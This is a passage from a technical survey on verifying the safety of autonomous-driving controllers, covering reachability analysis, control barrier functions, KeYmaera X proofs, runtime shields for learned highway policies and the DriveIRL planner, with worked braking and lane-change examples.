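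Da's own solution is to verify a strategy, which assigns a trajectory to each possible future. Each trajectory has to avoid collisions only in its own future. Two trajectories may differ only after their futures have visibly diverged and the sensing delay has passed, so the car never needs to know in advance what the slow car will do. The proof is that the trajectories for all futures that fit the observations so far have the same action now. One of those futures will occur, so the car is already following the trajectory that avoids collisions in it.

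Da's theorem covers the planning horizon, typically ten seconds or more. For an unbounded horizon, each trajectory would also have to end in a state that is safe to remain in. The strategy depends on continued observation. If the sensors fail after the car plans, only a trajectory that avoids all the reachable sets is still safe, and Da accepts that such a trajectory may not exist.

The safety guarantee also depends on the fallback's end state. Zhang and Fisac consider it a weak guarantee that the car will be at rest when a collision happens, because another vehicle may be unable to avoid the stopped car. On a highway, a fallback that stops in lane relies on the drivers behind to keep their distance. If the fallback has to reach the shoulder, it needs a free path across the lanes, so fewer states qualify as safe.

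Verification has to run at every planning step. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, point out that a planner that ignores the safety check can drive into situations where the fallback has to intervene uncomfortably. Their planner considers how the scene will most likely develop while keeping a safe response to the worst case, including vehicles hidden from view. So far it plans only the car's speed, and it assumes that the sensors detect everything in their line of sight.

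### Terminal sets in model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) computes the best sequence of actions over a fixed horizon, carries out the first action and then repeats the calculation from the new state. An ordinary MPC planner can drive into a state from which no sequence of actions meets its constraints. From the 15-metre state, for example, a three-second plan satisfies a no-collision constraint but leads to a state with no safe continuation.

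The remedy is to require the last state of every plan to lie in an invariant set, called the terminal set. Suppose the current plan has $N$ actions and ends in the terminal set. After the car takes the first action, the remaining $N-1$ actions still lead to the terminal set, and some further action keeps the car there. These $N$ actions form a new plan that meets all the constraints. So if the problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility.

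The set of states with positive margin can serve as the terminal set for car following. In the 15-metre example, the three-second plan ends with the ego car at 12 m/s, the leader at 6 m/s and a gap of 6 metres. The margin is then 6 − 12 + 2.25 = −3.75 metres, which is still negative, so the planner rejects the plan.

The argument assumes that the car ends up where the plan predicted. If the vehicle ahead brakes harder than predicted, the rest of the plan may no longer be safe. The plan must therefore satisfy its constraints for every behaviour of that vehicle covered by the proof, which makes the car drive more cautiously.

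A larger terminal set permits a shorter horizon. If the only terminal state is standing still, a car at 30 m/s needs a horizon of at least 5 seconds, or 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. With the positive-margin set, a much shorter horizon is enough, but someone has to find that set in advance.

Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, trains neural networks on safe sets computed offline by a numerical solver, so that they can supply terminal constraints from sensor observations. In simulations and tests with real robots, planners with these constraints avoided collisions better than planners with geometric or hand-designed ones, particularly when horizons were short or obstacles moved. Each network learns only a non-negative amount to subtract from the distance to the nearest obstacle, so a state inside a detected obstacle never counts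 as safe, however inaccurate the network is. This property doesn't establish recursive feasibility, because the network could still label an inevitable collision state as safe.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) reachability computes the largest possible safe set directly. Let $\ell(x)$ be positive when state $x$ is free of collision and zero or negative otherwise; the gap between the cars is one such function. The value $V(x)$ is the lowest $\ell$ that the car will ever reach from $x$ if it acts as safely as possible. In the discrete-time form used by Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, it satisfies

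$$V(x)=\min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u}V\big(F(x,u)\big)\Big\},$$

where $F(x,u)$ is the state that follows action $u$. If another driver also acts, the equation uses the worst next state for each $u$. A positive value means that the car can stay safe for ever, and a value of zero or less means that it can't guarantee this.

A solver starts with $V=\ell$ and applies the equation repeatedly. Each pass extends the horizon by one time step, here 0.1 seconds. After 30 passes, the 15-metre state still has a value of 6 metres, the same misleading result as in the short check. After 50 passes, which cover the ego car's full stopping time, the value has settled at −3.75 metres. The gap can be negative because the calculation lets the cars overlap. When one car follows another in a single lane and the leader brakes at least as hard as the follower, the exact value is the smaller of the present gap and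 the margin $m$.

An exact solution includes every state that the car could keep safe under the stated assumptions. It can still be conservative in practice, because it assumes the other driver always does the worst possible thing. The solution also gives the safest action in each state. Tabbara and colleagues describe a filter that lets the ordinary controller drive while the predicted next state has a positive value, and otherwise switches to the safest action.

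The main obstacle is computing time. Standard solvers divide each variable's range into grid points, so the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, a model with three variables (the gap and two speeds) needs a million points. Tabbara and colleagues use ten variables for an overtaking manoeuvre with three vehicles, which would need $10^{20}$ points. A grid also gives only an approximation, so a rigorous proof has to bound the error. Derajić judges that repeating the calculation for every newly observed environment takes too much computation, so the dissertation trains networks to imitate the results. For larger models, Derajić replaces the grid with a search over extreme actions, which handles up to 13 variables but gives approximate values.

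### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a function $h$ that is positive inside a safe set and zero on its boundary. It restricts each action by how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha\big(h(x)\big)\ \ge\ 0.$$

Here $f(x)+g(x)u$ is the rate at which the state changes under action $u$, so the first term is the rate of change of $h$. The function $\alpha$ increases with $h$ and is zero when $h$ is zero. The inequality therefore lets $h$ fall quickly when the state is far from the boundary but doesn't let it fall at all on the boundary, so the state can't cross. This gives the same assurance in continuous time that induction would give by checking one decision at a time.

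In the braking example, the margin $m$ can serve as $h$. With $\alpha(m)=km$ for some rate $k$, and the leader assumed to brake as hard as it can, the condition on the ego car's acceleration becomes

$$a_r\ \le\ b_{\min}\left(\frac{k\,m}{v_r}-1\right).$$

At 30 m/s and a gap of 25 metres, the margin is 6.25 metres. A cautious $k$ of 1 per second requires the car to brake at 4.75 m/s² or harder, while a $k$ of 5 per second permits a slight acceleration. When the margin reaches zero, the car must brake at the full 6 m/s² under either setting. A larger $k$ allows the car to use more of the safe set but leaves less room for delays. With a $k$ of 10 per second, a car that decides every tenth of a second could use up its whole margin between two decisions.

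A filter based on this inequality picks the permitted action closest to the one the learned policy proposed. When the inequality is linear in the action, as it is here, this is an optimisation problem small enough for a car to solve at every step. Finding a valid $h$ is much harder, because the car's brakes and steering must be strong enough to satisfy the inequality at every state in the set. The gap doesn't work as $h$, because its rate of change depends only on the two speeds, so the inequality doesn't constrain braking. Automated methods for finding $h$ become impractical as the number of variables grows, and they often return a set much smaller than the largest safe one.

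### Learned approximations of safe sets

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) combines a barrier function with a learned backup policy. The method starts from a small invariant set that can be verified, called the base set, such as driving near the lane centre at a steady speed under a simple controller. Reinforcement learning then trains the backup policy to reach the base set quickly without leaving the allowed region. The software checks a state by simulating the backup policy from that state for a fixed time. The state counts as safe if the simulated car stays in the allowed region and ends in the base set.

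Proving safety requires no guarantees about the learned backup policy. If the policy performs badly, its simulated drives fail and fewer states count as safe, so poor training restricts the car more but does not make it unsafe. The barrier condition limits every action so that the backup remains available. Yun and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe indefinitely, whatever the main policy proposes. The theorem requires exactly known dynamics without random disturbances, a verified base set and a start from a state that counts as safe. It also requires the condition to hold along the entire backup drive. Their software checks only a finite number of moments, so safety between them depends on making decisions often enough and on limits to how abruptly the dynamics change.

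They tested the method on a simple steered vehicle with a target speed of 5 m/s. The reference path swung 2.5 metres to either side, but the vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the lane centre, so it could not follow the path exactly. For each method, ten separately trained policies drove 1,000 episodes each.

| Method | Safe episodes | Typical sideways error |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalty for violations | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
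| Limit on average cost, with an adaptive penalty | 30.0% | 0.52 m |
| High penalty for violations | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Barrier function computed in advance | 100% | 1.75 m |
| Barrier with a hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m |
| Barrier with the learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m |

The policies with a high penalty had no failures in testing but have no safety proof, so only the statistical bound for failure-free test runs applies to them. With the learned backup, the theorem guarantees safety, and the test mainly shows how well the vehicle can drive under that guarantee.

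In a separate study with a longer backup simulation, the learned set covered 98.18% of the largest safe set, which the team had computed numerically by HJ reachability. The method therefore excluded little of the largest safe set in the one cross-section measured, at a speed of 5 m/s in a three-variable model with no other traffic. On a highway, the base set would also have to stay safe when other cars brake or cut in, which is a much harder requirement.

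Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, start from a driving policy that already works well. The policy's feasible set contains the states from which it would keep the car safe forever. The recoverable set contains the states outside the feasible set from which some other sequence of actions leads safely back to it. Their method leaves the policy unchanged in the feasible set and adds a learned correction in the recoverable set. They prove that the car stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in one of the two sets.

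The proof applies to the exact sets, but the tested software uses neural estimates of them. The network for the feasible set was trained on simulated drives of limited length, and every state in a drive without a failure was labeled safe. This has the same weakness as the three-second check, since a drive can end before an inevitable collision happens. The test results are therefore empirical evidence and don't guarantee that the deployed version is safe.

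Guan and Li tested 1,708 urban scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives. The original policy crashed or left the drivable area in 244 of them. The correction repaired 117 of these (48%) but made 13 of the 1,464 originally safe scenarios unsafe, so failures fell from 244 to 140, a net reduction of 43%. With exact sets and dynamics, the correction could not have made a safe scenario unsafe, so estimation errors must account for those 13. Ordinary retraining repaired a similar share of the unsafe scenarios (45.5%) but kept only 59.5% of the safe ones safe.

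In one repaired scenario, the original policy slowed for a red light and collided with a car entering from the side. The corrected policy accelerated instead and passed with 0.53 metres to spare. The sets in this study cover only collisions and the drivable area, so the proof would not show whether the car obeyed the light.

Tabbara and colleagues measure how wrong a learned HJ value tends to be. In their simulation, an ego car has to overtake another car on a highway while a third approaches from the opposite direction. They ran the learned safe policy from 10,000 sampled states and recorded how much the network overestimated the safety that the policy achieved. When they later use the network, they subtract from its estimates a margin that covered about 94% of these errors. If the reduced value of the next state is zero or less, the safe policy takes over.

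This procedure, called conformal prediction, guarantees at least a 94% probability that the allowance is large enough for a new state, provided that the new state is exchangeable with the sampled ones, meaning that it could equally well have been one of them. But the larger allowance makes the safe policy take over earlier, so the car visits different states from those in the sample. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this can break the assumption. In their tests, more cautious settings did not always reduce violations, possibly because the safe policy then took over in states unlike those it had trained on.

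Without a filter, the ego car hit another vehicle or left the road in 46% of 50 trials. With a filter that chose among five learned networks, the rate fell to 4%. When the filter used only one network, the rate ranged from 2% to 22% depending on the network, although the networks differed only in their random starting weights.

To account for the changed behaviour, Tabbara and colleagues add a second bound from fresh runs of the complete system. This bound requires independent starting states drawn from the conditions in which the car will be used. For 2 failures in 50 runs, the upper bound on the true failure rate is about 12% with 95% confidence. More runs would tighten the bound, but it would still cover only single manoeuvres of at most 200 time steps. Even at the observed failure rate of 4%, a car that overtook 17 times would have about a 50% chance of at least one violation.

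## Computer-checked proofs for learned highway controllers

Proofs about braking cars involve many small cases, and a person checking them by hand can miss one. Prebet and colleagues therefore had the theorem prover KeYmaera X check every step of their single-lane theorem. They then used the theorem to examine two neural networks they had trained in the simulator highway-env. They found that both networks were unsafe, although each had driven 1,000 test episodes without a crash.

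The task came from the ABZ 2025 conference. Its case study consists of a written specification for a highway controller, a simulator configuration and some trained agents.

### A logic for decisions and motion

KeYmaera X proves statements in differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. In dL, a system is modeled as a program that can give a variable a fixed or an arbitrary value, test a condition, follow a differential equation for some time, choose between two branches, or repeat a step any number of times. The formula $[\alpha]\phi$ means that $\phi$ is true after every possible run of the program $\alpha$, excluding runs that fail a test.

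Prebet and colleagues introduce the logic with a toy car whose controller sets the velocity $v$ directly, at least once every $T$ seconds. The position $p$ must stay above zero. The safety claim is

$$T>0\land p>0\ \rightarrow\ \big[(v:=*;\ ?(p+Tv>0);\ \text{drive})^*\big]\ p>0 .$$

Here $v:=*$ sets the velocity to any value. The test after the question mark keeps only velocities that would leave the car at a positive position after $T$ seconds. "Drive" moves the car for up to $T$ seconds, and the outer star repeats the three steps any number of times. One proof therefore covers every controller whose choices pass the test, however it makes them.

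The proof is by induction, with $p>0$ as the invariant. For realistic systems, finding the invariant is often the hard part. Verifying such systems is undecidable in general (Platzer, 2025), so no program can settle every case automatically.

The highway model is a loop of four steps:

$$\big(\text{ctrl}_o;\ (\text{ctrl}_e\,\cup\,?\,t<t_e+T);\ \text{accelCorr};\ \text{dyn}\big)^* .$$

In the first step, the other car picks any acceleration within its limits. Then the ego car's controller runs, or the program skips it if its last run, at time $t_e$, was less than $T$ seconds ago. The response time can therefore change from one decision to the next. The third step sets the acceleration to zero for a car that has stopped or reached its top speed, so that braking never makes a car reverse. The last step moves both cars.

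The theorem also allows the ego car's braking to vary between a guaranteed minimum $b_{\min}$ and a maximum $b_{\max}$. It still applies if the brakes weaken during a long descent, as long as braking never falls below $b_{\min}$.

### Three cases for one acceleration

The ego car's controller may propose any acceleration $a_r$, but it has to check the proposal before using it. The check compares the margin $m$, the gap that would remain if both cars now braked to a stop, with what the proposal could cost:

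- If the ego car brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, a positive margin is enough. The margin uses $b_{\min}$ even when the car is braking harder, because the harder braking may not last.
- If the ego car brakes more gently but would still stop within $T$ seconds, the check uses its actual stopping distance, $v_r^2/2|a_r|$.
- In all other cases, the margin must exceed the most it can lose before the next decision, by the same formula as in the induction for a car that brakes in its lane.

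If the proposal fails, the controller brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder instead.

When both stopping distances are written out, the last condition is the RSS safe distance, with $T$ as the response time and the acceleration the car has chosen in place of the largest it might choose. This match is expected because, according to *Safety enforcement for autonomous vehicles using Asmeta*, another response to the same case study, the specification suggests the RSS formula.

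The case of a car that stops between two decisions is easy to overlook. Suppose a car rolls towards an obstacle at 1 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s², with $T$ at 1 second and $b_{\min}$ at 5 m/s². The car stops after a third of a second, but the general formula treats it as reversing for the remaining two-thirds and gives a required distance of −0.1 metres. The car actually needs 0.17 metres, so a gap of 0.1 metres would satisfy the formula but end in a collision.

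Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, found the same error in their own KeYmaera X models and show how a proof can miss it. If the model makes the car move for exactly $T$ seconds between decisions, instead of at most $T$, KeYmaera X accepts a proof with the faulty formula. The theorem then covers only the states at the end of each full cycle, and the collision happens earlier.

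### What the theorem states

With $d$ as the gap between the cars, the theorem for an ego car that follows another is

$$\text{ctx}\land d\ge 0\land m>0\land t_e=t-T\ \rightarrow\ [\text{model}]\ d\ge 0 .$$

"ctx" stands for the limits on speeds and accelerations. The condition on $t_e$ makes the ego car's controller run immediately. If the margin is positive at the start, the cars never overlap, however many times the loop repeats. Because the motion step can end at any moment, the theorem also covers the time between decisions. KeYmaera X checked this part, a proof of 21,068 steps, in about 15 seconds.

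The other part of the theorem applies when the ego car is ahead. The worst case is a follower that accelerates to top speed and never brakes, and the ego car's fallback is to accelerate too. The experiments use a top speed of 40 m/s and an acceleration of 5 m/s². With these values, an ego car at 30 m/s needs two seconds to match the speed of a follower at 40 m/s. In that time the ego car covers 70 metres and the follower 80, so the initial gap must be more than 10 metres.

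RSS has no such rule about a driver behind, because the rule could conflict with the duty to brake for a car in front. The theorem avoids this conflict only because the road ahead of the ego car is empty in the model.

### Three ways to apply the proof to a network

The controller in the theorem picks an acceleration, but the networks choose between braking, holding speed and accelerating. Prebet and colleagues therefore wrote a second model with these three actions and proved that it refines the first, meaning that the first model can do everything the second can, so the safety proof also applies to the second model. A technique called ModelPlex turned the verified controller into an inequality that depends only on the current state and the network's output.

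When the ego car follows another and its margin is positive, braking always satisfies the inequality. Whether holding speed or accelerating also satisfies it depends on the gap. In the experiments, $T$ is 1 second, $b_{\max}$ is 5 m/s² and $b_{\min}$ is either 3 or 5 m/s². With $b_{\min}$ at 3 m/s² and both cars at 30 m/s, the margin is positive only if the gap exceeds 60 metres. Holding speed requires a gap of more than 90 metres, and accelerating at 5 m/s² requires about 147 metres.

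A runtime monitor checks each of the network's choices against the inequality and switches to a fallback, in this case braking, if the choice fails. The team followed a method called VeriPhy, which can also generate code whose arithmetic is proven correct, but they used a Python version without that guarantee.

The network ranks all three actions, and a shield removes those that fail and selects the highest-ranked action left. If the network ranks accelerating first and holding speed second, and only accelerating fails, the shield holds the speed, whereas the monitor would brake. The team calls this kind of shield justified speculative control, and it can also restrict the network during training.

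Verification takes place before the car drives and makes runtime checks unnecessary. It must show that the network chooses a permitted action in every state of the invariant set. Mitsch explains in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that more familiar methods fall short because they either check the network in isolation, which leaves out its interaction with the environment, or include the environment but often cover only a finite time. VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, combines a check of the network with a dL proof. The dL proof already covers the motion of the cars and unlimited time, so only the network remains to be checked.

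That question involves squared speeds, which most network verifiers can't handle, so Prebet and colleagues used NCubeV, which accepts polynomials. When a proof fails, NCubeV can list every region of states in which the network chooses the wrong action.

### Clean tests and thousands of counterexamples

The first network had two layers of 256 neurons. The team tested it from 1,000 starting states inside the invariant set, where a crash is always avoidable. In the default environment, formulas control the car ahead. In the braking environment, the car ahead makes an emergency stop, and the ego car can brake at only 3 m/s². The table, from a conference talk by Prebet and colleagues, gives the average reward and the share of drives that ended in a crash.

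| Environment | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 17.63, 0% | 16.72, 0% | 17.63, 0% |
| Braking | 5.44, 99.6% | 16.47, 0% | 16.47, 0% |

The network never crashed in the default environment, but it crashed in 996 of 1,000 drives when the leader braked hard. The monitor and the shield each prevented all of these crashes. In default traffic, the monitor reduced the reward by about 5%, while the shield had no measurable effect on it, probably because the shield could hold the speed where the monitor braked. The shield held the speed in 6.3% of time steps, and the monitor never did. Their rewards were the same in the braking environment, where braking is usually the only safe choice.

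NCubeV then searched the whole invariant set. The next table shows its results for this network and for a second one the team trained afterwards.

| Network | Search time | Counterexample regions | Crashes, default | Crashes, braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2 cars | 3.6 hours | 14,917 | 538 | 3,593 |
| Second, 2 to 5 cars | 1.9 hours | 11,059 | 4,852 | 8,713 |

A counterexample region is a set of states in which the network picks an action that fails the inequality. The guarantee no longer holds after such an action, but a crash doesn't always follow, since the leader may not brake. The team simulated driving from a representative state in each region to find actual crashes. The last two columns show how many of these drives ended in a collision. These counts aren't failure rates, because the starting states were chosen for being dangerous and the number of regions depends on how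 the verifier divides the set.

Braking in time would have prevented all 538 of the first network's crashes in default traffic. Prebet and colleagues suggest three reasons why it hadn't learned to do so. The simulated lead cars rarely brake hard. In training, the ego car's brakes always worked at full strength, although the specification allows weaker ones. And the simulator starts episodes from a small part of the possible states.

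They therefore changed the training so that four-fifths of episodes started inside the invariant set and, at each step, a car had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop. To make the task and the verification easier, they assumed full braking strength at all times and reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons. This second network had no crashes in 1,000 drives behind a braking leader, but NCubeV found the 11,059 regions in the table.

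The second search also favored the network by assuming that each further car ahead was faster than the one behind it, so the leader would never have to crash into the traffic in front. The two rows of the table differ in the number of cars and in the assumed brakes, so comparing them doesn't show which network is worse.

### Where the simulator and the specification disagree

Some of the second network's crashes seemed to refute the theorem. In 181 drives in default traffic and 40 with a braking leader, the ego car would have crashed even if it had braked at once. The cause was numerical error in the simulator, which moves cars in short time steps (the Euler method). In the simplest version of this method, a car keeps its old speed for the whole step, so at ten steps per second a car braking to a stop from 30 m/s travels 1.5 metres too far. With finer steps, braking at once prevented these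 crashes, but nearly all the crashes that the network caused remained.

A more serious disagreement concerned the "brake" command, which can make a slow car accelerate in the agents that came with the case study. The slides by Prebet and colleagues add the reverse case, in which "faster" slows a car that is travelling above its target speed. A monitor would not have helped, because its fallback is "brake", so it could have detected the danger correctly and then made the car accelerate towards it.

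The team therefore trained new networks whose actions set the acceleration directly. This setting takes a minimum and a maximum, but if a user enters a list of three accelerations, the simulator uses the first two as the limits without giving a warning.

Prebet and colleagues also had to change the shield, which originally acted only while the traffic behaved as the dL model predicts. The simulator departed from the model so often that this condition would have switched the shield off in most states. They replaced this condition with a check that the state lies in the invariant set, and loosened the check's speed limits because the simulator sometimes produces impossible speeds. The theorem applies only to the model, so the zero crash rates with the shield are test results for the simulator.

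Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env, as it stands, is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. They also ask whether they should have changed the model to fit the simulator. They changed the simulator instead because the written specification agreed with the model, but many projects have no such specification.

### What the model leaves out

The theorem covers one straight lane and one other car. It models each car as a point without tyres, mass or steering, and adds a fixed length to the required gap. It assumes that the chosen acceleration takes effect immediately and that the measured positions and speeds are exact. In their talk, Prebet and colleagues call the two-car case the core question even for roads with several lanes. But in a lane change the ego car gains a new leader and a new follower at the same time, and the theorem doesn't show that one acceleration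 can satisfy the conditions for both.

The proof also uses exact real numbers, while a car's computer rounds them. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) aim to guarantee that neural controllers are safe under finite precision.

### A cruise controller learned from human drivers

Prebet and colleagues trained neither of their networks on human driving, but Lin, Verwer and Dolan (2019) had earlier started from human data. In *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data*, they took a controller that imitates how people follow other cars and checked it with SpaceEx, a tool that computes a set containing every state a system can reach.

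The controller is a hybrid automaton, which switches between several driving modes. In each mode, a simple formula sets the acceleration:

$$a_r=C_1(v_f-v_r)+C_2\,(d-\alpha-\beta v_r).$$

The first term depends on the difference in speed, and the second on the difference between the actual and preferred gaps. The four constants come from the data. The gap and the two speeds fall into one of ten regions, and a change of region can trigger a change of mode. Because the recordings didn't contain every possible sequence of regions, Lin and colleagues added the missing transitions and made the controller return to its initial mode whenever it encountered an unrecorded sequence.

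In the highway check, the leader could hold its speed or brake at up to 4 m/s², at any speed between 22 and 33 m/s, and the follower started 150 metres behind. Verification with SpaceEx showed that the learned controller could collide. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contain no collisions or near-collisions. For a version with one mode, the formula gives a braking rate of at most 1.7 m/s² even when the ego car approaches a stationary car at 33 m/s, although 4 m/s² is available.

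They then added a rule that overrides the learned formula with full braking when the gap falls below a set headway, such as two seconds. SpaceEx found no reachable collision with this rule, even when the follower accelerated at random instead of using the learned formula, so the headway rule alone provides the safety.

The rule barely changed how closely the controller matched human driving. Over whole trajectories from NGSIM, the controller's error was 0.104 with the rule and 0.108 without it. With the rule, a conventional cruise controller had an error of 0.139 and a neural network 0.241. The rule also made the controller drive more abruptly, with about ten times as much jerk, though still less than the human drivers produced.

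This proof is narrower than the dL theorem. It holds only for particular numbers and a particular starting distance, and it assumes that the lead car on the highway never drives slower than 22 m/s, so it doesn't cover the end of a traffic jam. At 33 m/s a two-second headway is 66 metres, but a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 136 metres to stop. Lin and colleagues also verified a rule based on braking distance. SpaceEx accepts only linear conditions, so they replaced the squared speed with the speed times the maximum speed, which makes the gap larger than necessary at lower speeds. They advise against this rule because it leads to poor car-following and traffic jams.

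### A proof that leaves the controller open

Selvaraj and colleagues designed their models to work with any driving algorithm, including a learned one. A nominal controller proposes an acceleration, and a small safety controller accepts it or brakes. The proof allows the proposed acceleration to take any value within limits, and shows that the car never passes a critical position faster than a critical speed. If the car must stop behind an obstacle, for example, the critical speed is zero.

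Selvaraj and colleagues verified five versions of the safety controller and compared three of them. The cautious version assumes that the car might accelerate as hard as possible until the next decision. A more permissive one uses the acceleration that the nominal controller has requested. Suppose a car travels at 25 m/s, decides every half second and can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s². If it is already braking gently at 2 m/s², the cautious version intervenes 80 metres before the critical position and the permissive one at 70. The researchers used KeYmaera X to prove that the permissive version never intervenes earlier than the other two, whatever the values, whereas test drives could have shown this only for the cases tested.

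The proof by Selvaraj and colleagues relies more on other components than the one by Prebet and colleagues. A separate module must always supply a critical position far enough ahead for the car to stop. When another car cuts in closely, there may be no such position, in which case the theorem does not apply. Prebet and colleagues include the other car in the model, so they could prove that its braking never creates this problem in a single lane. Selvaraj and colleagues treat their assumptions as requirements for the engineers who build the other components. They list disturbances and delays as future work.

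### Why the training method does not matter

None of these controllers came from IRL. Prebet and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning in the simulator, and Lin and colleagues fitted formulas to recorded car-following without inferring an objective. The dL proofs would apply equally to a policy trained on a learned objective, because they do not refer to a reward, a dataset or a training algorithm. The monitor and the shield check only the current state and the proposed action, while verification checks the finished network.

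IRL often produces an objective for a planner, though, rather than a network that outputs actions. A shield still works in this case, since it can remove the candidate plans whose first acceleration fails the inequality before the planner picks the best of the rest. Verification in advance is harder, because the planner runs an optimisation at every step, whereas NCubeV analyses a fixed network.

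Training affects how often the shield has to intervene. A policy that has learned a two-second gap stays 60 metres behind its leader at 30 m/s. With one decision per second and guaranteed braking of 3 m/s², it would have to drop back to more than 90 metres to hold that speed. With guaranteed braking of 5 m/s², a gap of more than 30 metres would be enough, so the shield would not change the policy's usual following distance.

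## Enforcing constraints while the car drives

A car can use a learned objective unchanged and still obey hard constraints if other software limits the options that the objective ranks. Engineers can then retrain the objective on new drivers without redoing the safety argument. Depending on the design, the software can delete an unsafe option from a list before scoring, exclude it from an optimisation, replace it with the nearest safe action, or switch to a fallback manoeuvre.

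### One lane change in four designs

Suppose the ego car is 25 metres behind the truck, both at 80 km/h, and a car in the left lane is 60 metres behind the ego car at 120 km/h. The lane behind that car is empty. If the ego car pulls out now, the faster car needs a gap of 72 metres, assuming a response time of 1 second and braking of 8 m/s² for every vehicle. The faster car will have passed in about seven seconds.

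A filter-then-score planner starts from a list of candidate trajectories, such as staying behind the truck, pulling out now, pulling out in five seconds, and pulling out in ten. The filter deletes pulling out now because the gap to the other car is 60 metres and the required gap is 72. It also deletes pulling out in five seconds, when the other car will be only 4 metres behind. The planner then scores the remaining two with the learned objective, which penalises lost time, so it probably picks pulling out in ten seconds.

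Constrained optimisation needs no list. The planner solves

$$\min_{\zeta}\ \theta\cdot f_\zeta\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x_k)\ge 0\ \text{ for } k=1,\dots,N,$$

where $\theta\cdot f_\zeta$ is the learned cost of trajectory $\zeta$, $x_k$ is the state after $k$ steps, and $h$ is negative in states that break a rule. This planner can pull out as soon as the other car has passed, about three seconds earlier than the list allowed. But pulling out in front of the other car and pulling out behind it are separate options with no safe trajectory in between, so a solver that improves a plan in small steps can get stuck in the worse one. Planners therefore often choose the lane and the order of the cars first, and then optimise the motion.

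Optimising a trajectory within constraints also takes time. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) timed a learned planner with Lab2Car, software that turns a learned trajectory into constraints and optimises within them. The planner and Lab2Car together took 73 milliseconds on average and 247 at worst, long enough for a car at 30 m/s to travel more than 7 metres. With a lighter smoothing step instead of Lab2Car, the planner took 15 milliseconds on average and 26 at worst.

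With action replacement, a policy proposes one action at a time. If it proposes to pull out and accelerate at 2 m/s², pulling out fails the check. Accelerating in the lane is also unsafe, because doing so for a second behind the truck requires a gap of 29 metres and the ego car has 25. Holding speed requires only 22 metres, so the nearest safe action is to hold speed in the lane. The policy may propose the same action at every step until the other car has passed, and the software replaces it each time.

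The meaning of "nearest" depends on the form of the action. For steering angles and accelerations, a control barrier filter makes the smallest change that satisfies its inequality. For a short list of actions, the software takes the next one in the policy's ranking. SafetyNet, a planner that has driven in San Francisco, works on whole trajectories. Tomov and colleagues describe it as projecting an infeasible learned trajectory onto a set of prepared lane-following ones.

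Fallback switching needs only one safe alternative. If the proposal to pull out fails the safety check, a separate controller takes over and typically brakes in the lane. The ego car then drops back from the truck, although it could safely have held its speed. If the check fails when the car is halfway across the lane marking, braking in the lane is no longer enough, and the fallback must include either finishing the lane change or returning to the original lane.

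### When no option passes

Suppose a van at 60 km/h cuts in 10 metres in front of the ego car. If the van braked at 8 m/s², it would stop within 17 metres, leaving the ego car 27 metres to stop in. The ego car would need 31 metres, even if it braked at once. The filter's list is therefore empty, the optimisation has no solution, no safe action exists to replace the policy's choice, and the fallback manoeuvre isn't safe either.

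*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls a state dangerous when nothing has gone wrong yet but every action carries more risk than the designer accepts. A state is critical if only some actions are acceptable, and safe if all of them are. In a dangerous state, their software permits only the action with the lowest risk. Other designs use a fixed response such as braking, or let the planner break a constraint but penalize it heavily.

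None of these responses restores the guarantee. They still matter a great deal because the van will probably not brake hard, and a car that brakes at once has a good chance of avoiding it, unlike a car whose planner returns an error message.

### DriveIRL

DriveIRL is a filter-then-score planner that learns its scoring function through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) present it in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as the first IRL-based planner to drive a car in dense city traffic. They built it at Motional, a self-driving car company, and tested it in Las Vegas.

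The generator usually produces 50 to 150 candidate trajectories. Each follows the planned route with a constant acceleration, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s². A neural network with about 88,700 parameters then scores those that pass the filter. The team trained it by maximum-entropy IRL on 556 hours of driving by skilled humans, with features such as time to collision, the gap ahead and maximum jerk. They were mainly interested in how the car follows others, so they removed every scene with a lane change, and the results don't cover overtaking.

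As in fail-safe planning, the filter checks whether the car would stay clear if it followed each candidate plan for one more second and then braked. It assumes that the car's braking builds up gradually to 2.5 m/s² and that all other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s². If the predicted gap to the vehicle ahead ever falls below 1.5 metres, the filter deletes the candidate.

The filter assumes that the leader brakes at 3.5 m/s², which is mild for an emergency, but it also underestimates how hard the ego car can brake, so the two errors partly cancel. If the leader is no faster than the ego car, and the ego car can brake at about 4.2 m/s² or more, the gap that the filter requires is also enough for a leader that brakes at 8 m/s².

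The same pessimism can make the filter delete every candidate too early. For example, an ego car might be travelling at 80 km/h, 20 metres behind a vehicle at 60 km/h. If that vehicle braked at 3.5 m/s², the ego car could brake at 5 m/s² and stop 10 metres short of it. But the filter replaces the ego car's hard braking with gentle braking after one second, finds a collision, and deletes even the most cautious candidate.

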